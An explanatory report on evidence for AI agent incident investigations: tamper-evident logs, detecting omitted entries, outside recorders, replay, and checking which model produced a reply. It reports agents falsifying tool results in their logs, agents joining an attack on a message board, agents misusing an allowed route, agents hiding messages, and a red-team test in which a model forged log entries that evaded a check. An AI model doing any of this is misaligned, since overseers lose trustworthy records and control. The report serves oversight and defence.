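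Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that *NovaFabric* rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. The system can also export a package that an auditor should be able to verify with ordinary tools, but no independent auditor has tried yet. Independent verification would be a valuable test for any of these designs, because a regulator will need to check logs from many companies without installing each company's software.

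### Who should hold the key

A log entry can be false even if its signature or chain is valid. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and making its harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, yet the chain verified in all 28 runs.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that *NovaFabric* has the same limit, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will reveal it. Figuera, who is promoting a rival design, surveyed other projects that issue signed receipts for agents' actions. In nearly all of them, the signing key belongs to the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator runs. The exception is Signet, in which the server that the agent calls also signs.

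Moving the signing key away from the agent is still worthwhile. *NovaFabric* signs entries in a separate collector program, so an agent that corrupts its own process does not automatically gain the key. Brömme suggests keeping keys in hardware, or splitting a key so that several parties must cooperate to sign. These steps make it harder for an agent or a single employee to forge entries, but a company that controls every part can still forge them.

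Requiring two signatures has a similar weakness. *NovaFabric* can require different keys for proposing and approving a change, but one person may hold both. The company would also need to show who controls each key.

Figuera would give the signing key to the service that receives the agent's request. A bank, for example, would sign a receipt for each payment request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a log with outside witnesses. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt. But services would have to agree to issue receipts, and Figuera concedes they currently have no reason to.

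The owner of a personal computer often keeps its log too. Zhang's system stops agents from altering the log, but someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves outside checkpoints and protected hardware to future work.

### The gap before a checkpoint

A checkpoint protects a log entry only after the company deposits it. Suppose a company deposits a checkpoint every midnight and its agent causes harm at 10:00. Staff then have 14 hours to rewrite the day's log, and the midnight checkpoint will match the false version. Hashes in a company's first notice to a regulator have the same weakness, because the company already knows something has gone wrong when it sends them.

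More frequent deposits shrink the gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost for 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, assuming one event a second:

| Events per checkpoint | Longest gap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

The cost estimates combine computing work measured on a test network with assumed prices, so actual costs will vary. On Ethereum's main network, the middle option would cost $6,885.

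The gap can be much longer if an agent is less busy. An agent that performs 20 actions a day would take five days to fill a batch of 100, so a company should also set a maximum time between checkpoints. Even then, a checkpoint may be late because the network is unavailable or because the company holds it back while deciding what to do about an incident. Someone outside the company therefore has to notice when a checkpoint is late. A regulator could require a fixed schedule and ask the company to explain any checkpoint that did not arrive.

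### Whether a public ledger is worth using

An outside party other than a blockchain can hold the checkpoints. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, an outside service timestamps the root of each batch. *NovaFabric* uses a timestamp and a witnessed log. Brömme accepts that timestamps, public logs or a ledger with restricted membership could replace the blockchain, as long as everyone understands whom they are trusting.

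Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the one unique advantage of a public blockchain is that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. The checkpoint also survives if the company that made it goes out of business. This could be useful when two companies in different countries blame each other's agents and neither accepts the other's logs.

Even with a blockchain, the parties still need some advance agreement, because a checker has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company's recorder. The design relies on the company to publish that information separately. If the parties don't agree on the account before an incident, a company could run two recorders and later present whichever history suits it better.

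A timestamp alone has a similar weakness. The timestamping service signs any hash it receives, so a company could timestamp an honest log and a doctored one at about the same time, then produce whichever suited it. A witness that keeps every checkpoint and requires a consistency proof with each new one would catch this.

For mandatory incident reports, a regulator can choose such a witness in advance or act as one. A log of 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100 events produces only 1,000 hashes, or 32 KB. If the regulator worries that one witness might collude with the company or lose its records, it can require two. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a public log or timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

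They did not test their blockchain against either alternative, so there is no measured evidence that it detects more tampering. An ordinary outside witness seems good enough for most incident reports. A rule could let companies choose the technology but specify how independent the witness must be, how often it must receive checkpoints, and how long it must keep them.

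## Showing that nothing was left out

Checkpoints protect the entries in a log, but they can't be used to detect an event that the harness never recorded. If an agent sends an email and its harness writes no entry for it, the hashes still match and the signature is still valid.

Many statements in an incident report claim that something did not happen. A company may report that its agent contacted no other customers, or that an unauthorised payment was the only one. A regulator can rely on such a statement only if the log would have recorded any other contacts or payments.

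### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Zhao proves that signing a log cannot show that nothing was left out. The proof distinguishes the audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, from independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team. The audited party writes its own log and may leave actions out, but Zhao assumes that it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it.

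A decision rule checks a claim against the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose the claim is that a person approved every email the agent sent outside the firm in March. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails and a person approved both. In another, it also sent a third email without approval and left that email out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

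Zhao concludes from this lemma that, in general, a sound rule can never return "supported" if an extra violation could always have occurred without changing the independent records. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help if they cover only the entries that the audited party submitted, because an omitted email changes none of them. Likewise, if only the agent's own log records that a person approved an email, no sound rule can return "supported" for a claim that depends on that approval.

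These worst-case results show that a log alone cannot rule out an omission, but they do not show how often omissions happen. A regulator who needs to know only what probably happened could still give some weight to a log from a well-tested harness. As a rough indication of the risk, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five coding harnesses would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so the risk may depend heavily on which harness produced the log.

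### Why a violation is easier to prove

A single unapproved email refutes the claim that an agent sent no email without approval. If authenticated records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete approval log contains no approval for it, the claim is false even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an investigator needs evidence about every email the agent sent.

A company's own log is more useful for showing what its agent did wrong than for showing that the agent did nothing else wrong. A few entries may be enough to show that the agent made an unapproved payment, but showing that it made only one requires a record that would have captured any others.

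*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) goes further and calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". That seems too sweeping, since a log entry that counts against the company that wrote it can be good evidence. The paper more usefully recommends that auditors publish, with every opinion, how independent they were of the audited company, whether they relied on the same AI models, and where their evidence came from.

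### The fourth email

In Zhao's email case, the agent's signed log shows three emails with attachments, and the mail gateway's log shows four. The authorisation server has no approval for the fourth. Either the agent or a person using its account may have sent it.

What follows depends on who sent it:

- If the agent did, its log is incomplete. The email also broke the firm's policy, provided that the approval log is complete.
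- If a person did, the email falls outside the claim about the agent, and the agent's log may be complete after all.

The gateway could have settled the question by recording which program sent each email. *Auditable Agents* makes the more general point that if a rule depends on a field missing from the records, nobody can tell from those records whether the agent complied, however many events they contain.

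Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent but suggests doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, re-signing the shortened log, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### How well the model's assumptions hold

For incident reports, the independence assumption matters most. In the email case, the agent's team, the gateway and the authorisation server all belong to the same firm. The gateway is independent enough for an internal auditor checking the agent's team. A regulator investigating the whole firm should be more cautious, because managers may control all three records. If they do, none of the records counts as independent under Zhao's model, and the regulator needs a record from outside the firm.

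Independent records can also be incomplete. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software caused a partial loss of more than two weeks of customers' security logs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The affected products included Entra, which many companies use to manage sign-ins and permissions. If an authorisation server lost the record of an approval and nobody noticed, an investigator could conclude that an approved email had broken the rules. Zhao avoids this in theory by requiring a complete approval log, but someone then has to show that the log is complete.

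The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is also doubtful. The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified some of their recorded tool calls and results. In the email case, an employee could send a message from the shared account and then add an entry blaming the agent. Dropping this assumption does not weaken the result about completeness, because allowing more possible histories can only make a claim harder to support, but it weakens the case for "contradicted" when the agent's own log is the only evidence of who acted.

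Finally, the model assumes that an approval from a signed-in account is the account holder's own. An agent that controls an employee's browser might be able to click "approve" itself. For the assumption to be reasonable, a company would need to keep the agent away from the approval screen or require a second device.

### Testing a second record

Dai and colleagues tested how much a second record helps. Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they placed a recorder outside the harness at those two points. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, logged every request to the model and every reply. Other software logged the programs the agent started and the files it changed.

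The researchers then compared this outside log with the harness's own record. Entries found only in the outside log were possible omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record were possible fabrications or rewrites.

The first test of this comparison used the 28 aider runs with false records. Half of the records were missing a reply, and the other half had an added claim that "every test passes". The comparison detected all 28 false records, none of which the harness's hash chain had caught, and flagged none of 28 ordinary aider runs.

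An AI examiner did worse. When the researchers asked it directly whether each record was faithful, it flagged all 14 with the added claim but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also flagged 5 of 13 faithful records.

The 28 runs were an easy test of the comparison, because the researchers knew what was false and had already worked with that log format. They followed it with harder ones, altering one place in each record and checking the records one at a time:

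| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, second model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 under exemptions chosen beforehand; 1 of 115 after adding more |
| Three harnesses, third model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same model and rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness may legitimately write without sending to the model. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because a run's final tool result never goes back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy. The other two tests are more convincing because the researchers set the rules before the runs. The original scoring script could not properly read one harness's database and found only three of that harness's eight omissions. The table uses a corrected reading that found all eight.

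The researchers also used the comparison to find the exchanges missing from SWE-agent's transcripts. The third model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the transcripts.

Dai and colleagues then gave an AI model the rules and the outside log, and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded, because the check tested only whether the model had produced that sentence at some point. After the first of two rounds, the researchers changed one line of a stricter version of the check, which caught all 50 attempts in the second round. The stricter version also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

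Recording only the traffic with the model would have missed another kind of falsification. In one experiment, the researchers made the harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the proxy also recorded the false result. The log of the agent's environment contained the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit code revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. A similar log might have exposed the false tool results in the Hugging Face transcripts, as long as the agents could not alter it.

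These tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they are weak evidence about agents that run for days or work through a web browser. The design also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the outside log, which in an incident inquiry may be the company under investigation.

The model provider's copies of model calls offer a partial check on the company. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with three harnesses, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. A regulator would also have to request the copies before the provider deleted them.

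### Sending every action through a gateway

A gateway is the most direct way to build a second record. The company blocks every route out of the agent's computing environment except one, and a program on that route records the traffic. In the 84 runs, each harness ran in a closed network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection bypassed it. The proxy typically added about one millisecond to a call. *Auditable Agents* reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it happens and keeps a tamper-evident record.

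A gateway can also prevent harm. Zhao suggests that the mail gateway check for an approval before delivering an email, which would have stopped the unapproved message to the press address.

A company that relies on a gateway needs to show that the agent could not get around it. The company could supply the network settings in force at the time and the results of attempts to connect by other routes. Dai and colleagues tried direct connections before repeating their test with false records, and the connections failed.

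Even then, an agent may misuse a route that the company meant to allow, as OpenAI's agents did with the package store Artifactory. An agent could also hide a message inside an ordinary document. Sardianos and colleagues warn that a recorder captures only what passes through it, and that an unrecorded channel leaves no visible gap in the record. They recommend that a company list its unrecorded channels before it makes any claim about completeness.

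### Numbered entries and regular signals

Sequence numbers make some missing entries visible. If a regulator receives entries 41, 42 and 44, someone has to explain what happened to entry 43.

*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes a standard way to detect missing messages in syslog, a common format for computer logs. The signing program regularly sends a signed list of hashes of earlier messages, with the number of the first message and a count. If message 43 never arrives, the recipient can see from the list that it existed, and can confirm its content if it turns up later. The lists are numbered too, so the recipient can also detect a missing list. Another number normally increases whenever the signing program restarts, which distinguishes one session from the next.

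This method finds messages that disappeared after the program signed for them. It can't find events that never became messages.

Numbering therefore reveals missing entries only if it happens before any are dropped. SWE-agent dropped some of the model's replies before saving its record. Numbering the entries as they were saved would have left no gaps, but a proxy that numbered the replies as they arrived from the model would have revealed the missing ones. HANSARD takes this second approach, with recorders outside the agents' control that number the events on each channel. Its alarms go off when the first entry after a gap arrives, which could alert staff while the agent is still running.

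Sequence numbers don't show whether a log stopped too early, because nothing follows the last entry. Regular "still running" entries help show this. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's AWS cloud account, uses a version of this method. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service produces a signed summary every hour that lists the log files delivered in that hour and links to the previous summary. It produces one even when there was no activity, so a quiet hour looks different from an hour in which the summaries stopped.

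CloudTrail also shows the limits. If a customer turns off the checking feature from 2 to 10 January, AWS never creates summaries for the log files delivered during that period. A delivery fault can delay summaries or put them out of order, so the chain may temporarily look broken even though nobody has tampered with it. An empty summary means only that the service delivered no log files in that hour. A recorder can keep sending regular signals while losing some of the events it should record.

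A related problem arises when an agent's record lacks a whole stage of its work. If the record contains no approval step, there may have been no approval, or the harness may have failed to record it. *Auditable Agents* suggests explicit entries for the start and end of each stage, but treats the problem as unsolved. An entry such as "approval not required" would remove some of the doubt, although a faulty harness could also write that entry by mistake.

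### Matching records from different sources

To match two records, an investigator chooses a type of action and a period, then looks for each event from one record in the other. Checking in both directions tests for omitted and invented events. In the email case, the recipient and the attachment's hash identify most messages. If the agent sends the same file to the same person twice, the investigator also needs each email to have an identifier that appears in both records.

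Timestamps are less reliable. Pustozerova and colleagues list delays, inconsistent clocks and conflicting data among the difficulties of reporting on systems spread over many machines. In Zhao's example, the approval came four seconds before the email was delivered. If the authorisation server's clock had been five seconds fast, the approval would have appeared to come after the delivery. A company should therefore record how far its clocks differed, and an investigator should not treat a gap of a few seconds as proof of a violation.

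Records from outside services are the strongest check on the company itself. A bank has its own record of a payment, and a recipient's mail server may have a record of an email. Sardianos and colleagues argue that nobody can defeat a dishonest record-keeper within one organisation, and that investigators can only expose inconsistencies between its records and another organisation's.

But outside records cover only actions that involve an outside service. If an agent reads a confidential file and does nothing else with it, no bank or mail server will have a record of that. The agent's log may also be the only way to find out which services it used, so if the log omits every trace of a service, the investigator may never contact that service.

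A second record creates a second store of sensitive data. Zhao recommends that it contain only the fields needed to settle the claim. For the email policy, the gateway could keep the time, recipient, attachment hash and sending program, but not the message text.

### Estimating how much is missing

If software can compare the two records, the investigator should match every event. Sampling is useful when each match takes human work, or when an outside service has to look up events one by one.

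Suppose a mail gateway recorded 40,000 emails from an agent. An investigator picks 100 at random from the gateway's list and finds all of them in the agent's log. If a share p of the emails were missing from that log, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − p)^100

Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%, so the investigator can say with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of the emails are missing. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 emails and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. If one of the 100 is missing, as in METR's final sample from the message board, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

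The sample has to come from the independent record, because emails picked from the agent's own log can't reveal what that log left out. The investigator should choose the sample after the company has handed over the log or deposited a checkpoint for it, so that the company can't predict the selection.

The calculation assumes that events are independent, which is often untrue of agents. A crash may wipe out the record of a whole run. If the 100 emails came from only 10 runs, and the harness kept or lost each run as a whole, the sample would contain only 10 independent observations. The limit would then be about 26%, so it would be better to sample runs instead of emails.

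A random sample with no missing emails is good evidence that a log is generally reliable, but much weaker evidence that nobody deliberately removed a few entries. Even if only 3% of 40,000 emails were missing, that would be 1,200 emails, and any of them could be the one that caused the harm. If a company had deliberately removed five emails, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 1.2% chance of including any of them. When investigators suspect deliberate removal, they should check every email to the people or accounts involved in the incident and use the random sample to judge the rest.

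### Declaring known gaps

Since no method covers everything, a report should state what its records could have missed. Zhao advises auditors who reach an "undecidable" verdict to name the record that would have settled the question, and to report a lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. For the email case, a declaration could look like this (the entry on unrecorded channels is an added example):

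| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Events and period | Emails with attachments from the agent's account to outside addresses, 1–31 March |
| Records and their writers | Agent's log, written by the agent; deliveries, by the IT team's mail gateway; approvals, by the identity team's authorisation server |
| Result of matching | Four deliveries at the gateway, three in the agent's log |
| Unexplained events | Sender of the fourth email unknown, no approval on file |
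| Lost records | One hour of approvals, lost while moving storage; one email affected |
| Unrecorded channels | Files uploaded through a web browser |
| What would settle the open question | A record of which program sent the fourth email |

The company should prepare part of this proof before any incident. Sardianos and colleagues propose a signed "readiness profile", which a company publishes before its agents start work. It lists the channels that the company records and the ones it knows it doesn't record. After an incident, investigators can distinguish evidence that the company never planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

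A company allowed to declare some channels unrecorded could declare so many that its log became useless. A regulator would need to set a minimum, such as an independent record of every payment or outgoing message, and let companies declare gaps only outside that minimum.

Regulators also have to decide whether a gap in the records should count against the company. Treating every missing record as a violation would punish companies for storage faults and might encourage them to overstate how complete their logs are. But if a gap always counts in the company's favour, companies have a reason to lose incriminating logs. A reasonable compromise is to penalise the loss of a required record as a breach in its own right, and to leave open what the agent did until other evidence settles it.

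## Identifying the system that ran and reproducing what it did

Even with a complete log, a regulator still doesn't know which system produced it or whether that system would do the same thing again. Rerunning the agent can help answer both questions, but people use "rerun" for three different procedures.

| Procedure | What runs again | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The software around the model, fed with recorded replies | Does the record fit together, and would a proposed fix have stopped this action? |
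| Recomputation | The model, on the recorded input | Did the claimed model produce this output? |
| Statistical reproduction | The whole agent, many times, in similar situations | How often does the behaviour occur, and has a fix made it rarer? |

A company that writes "we could not reproduce the behaviour" in its report should say which of these it tried.

### Replaying the recorded run

In a replay, the harness runs as before, but a program returns the recorded reply to each model or tool call. Because no model runs, the replies don't vary by chance.

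*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) adds an option that is useful for checking repairs. Investigators choose some steps to run live with new code and take the rest from the record. In one test case, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay sends the model's original order to the repaired trading tool, which blocks it. In all six test cases, the faulty code failed the test and the repaired code passed.

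A regulator could ask for such a test as evidence that a fix would have stopped the reported action. The test would show little more, because each recording contains only one input and a slightly different order might get through. The six cases were also small, and Chawla and Koul used simulated models.

Replay software must handle requests that are not in the record. The recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes stops with an error if the run departs from the record. This is the right choice for evidence, because a program that filled gaps with plausible replies would make a faulty record look sound.

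A replay cannot show that the record is true. If an agent falsified a tool result, the replay will return the false result every time. A replay also reveals nothing new about the model. *PACE* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses "replay" for runs that use stored model outputs and counts any run that calls the model again as a "non-deterministic replication". Incident reports could adopt the same distinction.

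### Why live reruns differ

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should produce the same output.

In practice, rerunning a model on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real models keep more digits but do vastly more additions, and a tiny difference can change which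 of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, which then affects every later token.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests from other customers the server is handling, because it processes requests in batches and its software splits up the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes. In an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines identifies this varying load as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of a large open model on the same input, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs.

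Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the additions, at a cost in speed:

- Thinking Machines reported a slowdown of 61.5% with its first version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of 34% for a faster one. In its tests, one prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials with the feature off, and always one with it on.
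- *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, of which only one needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and total output fell by 56%.
- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74% with the usual method. They instead pad every batch to the same size while the model writes its reply, and process each prompt separately beforehand. This raised output by 15% to 324% over the usual method, but it suits busy servers and is wasteful when few requests are running.

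*CoRun* guarantees identical outputs only when the hardware, software and number format are the same. An investigator who knows the model but not the type of chip may get a different output.

Given these costs, requiring every agent to run deterministically would be hard to justify. Turning on deterministic execution only after an incident would make the reruns match one another, but they might still differ from the original run, because nobody can recreate the batch it ran in.

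Agent runs are also harder to reproduce because the agent's environment changes. A website may have removed the malicious text, a database may have new entries, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes live reruns, in which the agent calls real tools again, from controlled ones, in which the investigator supplies a frozen environment. Saved replies are not enough for a controlled rerun, because the agent may make a request it did not make the first time. Investigators need a working copy of the database or website, or a rule for handling requests they cannot answer.

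Reproducing what a system did also requires deciding what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs on invented financial cases, including a set in which Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. The model gave the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%.

In one case, involving a negative trade price, all three runs were recorded as deciding to quarantine the record, but only the first called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. That difference could matter more to a regulator than the matching decisions. The decisions may not have matched either, because the test software also recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a decision in the model's answer.

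### Checking which model produced an output

The name on an invoice is weak evidence of which model ran. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama, an open model, deviated from the reference version. Providers may have substituted a cheaper model, compressed the original to save money, or made a mistake.

The strongest practical check requires the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues make use of the fact that a computer's "random" numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A common method of picking a token adds a random number to each token's score and takes the highest total. A verifier with the same weights and seed can redo the sum and compute a gap:

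gap = highest total − total of the token the provider reported

Each total is ℓ + T × g, where ℓ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and g is the random number.

Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 5.32 for "approve", 5.31 for "reject" and 1.30 for "escalate". If the record has "approve", the gap from the highest total is zero. If it has "reject", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it has "escalate", the gap is 4.02, which suggests that a different model or different settings produced the text.

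Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in tests. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated the original model from a version compressed to four bits per weight. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one of the models, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest examples came from several types of hardware.

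This check suits incident reports well because it works on a saved transcript. The verifier feeds the whole text into the model at once, which is faster than having the model generate it again. But the check works only if someone saved the exact input, settings and seed. It also confirms only the model's output, so it won't expose a tool result that an agent falsified before it reached the model.

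Outsiders cannot run this check on models whose weights are secret, which include most of the leading ones. The provider could run it in front of an inspector. In theory, the provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that it had done the computation correctly without revealing the weights. According to figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite, such a proof for 2,000 tokens from a fairly small model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. Some of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long.

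Other methods need only the text a service returns. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. The method first adjusts for temperature, since an honest provider may use an unusual one, and then counts the replies that are still far too surprising. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time.

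The method performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer with default settings. It never detected a 10% substitution, and it detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This result is the most relevant one for an incident inquiry because an investigator may need to rule out an unannounced switch between neighbouring versions.

*API-TAIL* also requires the claimed model's weights, but not the cooperation of the service under audit. *KBF* (2026) doesn't need the weights because it compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But it works only while the official service still offers the model, and it could not detect a change the developer made for everyone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that whether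 an auditor can detect a compressed model depends on the model and on the questions asked.

An audit that sends new questions to a service tests the service as it is on the day of the audit. If the provider updated the model after the incident, a clean result is weak evidence about the earlier version.

### Identifying versions by hash

Recording the system's version at the time of a run is easier than inferring it later. A company can hash each part of the system and log the hashes with every run. The manifest in *PACE* is a good example. It identifies the code, the software package, the model and its revision, and the random seed, and it includes hashes of prompts and policy settings.

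| Part | What its hash identifies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The exact trained model | Whether this file answered the request |
| System prompt and tool definitions | The standing instructions and the tools on offer | What the harness added during the run |
| Harness and its software libraries | The code that ran the agent | Settings and services outside the package |
| Agent memory and document stores | Their contents when someone copied them | Changes between the incident and the copy |

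Hashes let a provider commit to a model without revealing it. If a regulator received the hash of the weights before an incident, an inspector could later confirm that the provider was testing the same file. But the hash can't restore a deleted model, and it doesn't show how much two versions differ. A harmless change of file format and a complete retraining both produce a new hash.

The bigger gap is in proving that a stored model produced a particular reply, since a provider may have the right weights on disk but send the request to another model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings, searchable documents and serving system that produced it. They list it as a missing capability, and the AI Act does not define it.

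Specialised hardware can supply part of that link:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the server starts a protected program, the chip hashes the program. The program can in turn hash the weights it loads.
3. A verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The fresh number prevents the server from reusing an old answer.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against a list of approved versions.

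To connect the chip's statement to individual replies, the protected program also has to sign each one with a key that the statement covers. A log could then contain evidence that a known program with known weights produced each of the model's messages.

The statement covers only what the chip measured. It does not show that the program is free of faults, and it usually leaves out the agent's tools and the websites the agent visits, because these run elsewhere. Someone also has to examine the approved program, since a hash of unknown code is of little use to a regulator.

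The company under investigation may also own the machine, and physical access makes it a more dangerous opponent than a remote hacker. In 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from server processors by tapping the processors' connection to memory. A dishonest operator with such a key could forge the chip's attestations. Hardware attestation is still worth having for high-risk agents, since forging it takes far more effort than editing a version number, but a regulator should treat it as one piece of evidence among several.

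### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

Even when a regulator knows which model ran, estimating how likely the harm is to recur takes many live runs in similar situations. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000. The chance that n independent runs all come out clean is 0.999^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, an investigator needs:

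0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The investigator therefore needs 2,995 runs, or about 3,000.

| True rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

As with the sampled emails, 3,000 clean results put the rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day would still misbehave about ten times a day.

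Testing a fix takes many more runs. A company needs about 47,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a fix has halved the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If a company claims in its final report that an update "reduced" a rare behaviour, it is worth asking how many runs the claim is based on.

Investigators can save a lot of effort by starting their test runs closer to the harmful step. Suppose the agent reads a malicious web page in one run out of 100 and obeys it one time in ten, so the harmful behaviour occurs in 1 run out of 1,000. If investigators restore the agent's state just after it has read the page and run it from there, they need only 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. They can then use logs from ordinary use to find how often agents encounter such pages. This works only if someone saved the agent's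 full input and environment at that point.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much agents' behaviour can depend on their situation. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% quickly joined in. A test that ran each agent alone, as OpenAI had intended, might have missed this behaviour completely.

Those agents also influenced one another, so investigators would have to rerun whole groups, counting each group as one observation, to estimate how often such an attack would develop. An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, which is another reason to copy the original environment closely.

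### METR's proposal for investigating an agent's behaviour

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed wider investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 such incidents in a report in May.

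Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people and whether several copies worked together. They would also test whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They cannot settle this by reading the transcripts, so they would need to run the agent again.

The second set of questions concerns the cause. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. METR asked for the access needed to answer these questions, but received only part of it in OpenAI's August inquiry.

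| Access METR proposed | What it could show | What investigators had in August |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run the models | How often the behaviour recurs, and whether the agent would go further | No access to the main model |
| Full transcripts or environments | The sequence of actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Staff interviews | How staff built the systems and selected the data | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
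| Searches of training data | How often similar behaviour occurred during training | The origin of the behaviour was out of scope |
| Ablations | Whether a particular part of the training data contributed | The origin of the behaviour was out of scope |

An ablation is an experiment that removes part of the training data, retrains the model and compares the results. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain why so many followed requests from the board. Investigators could test this explanation by searching the training data for such examples, retraining a model without them, and checking whether it still joined the attack.

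Ablations are the hardest part of the proposal to carry out. Retraining a leading model can be extremely expensive, and a result from a smaller model may not apply to it. Searching the training data is much cheaper, but it can show only that the data contained similar behaviour, not that this caused the incident. It would be sensible to search first and retrain only when a specific suspicion justifies the cost.

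METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts sooner. This approach fits the EU's staged reporting, but the later reports are possible only if the company has kept the models and the training data.

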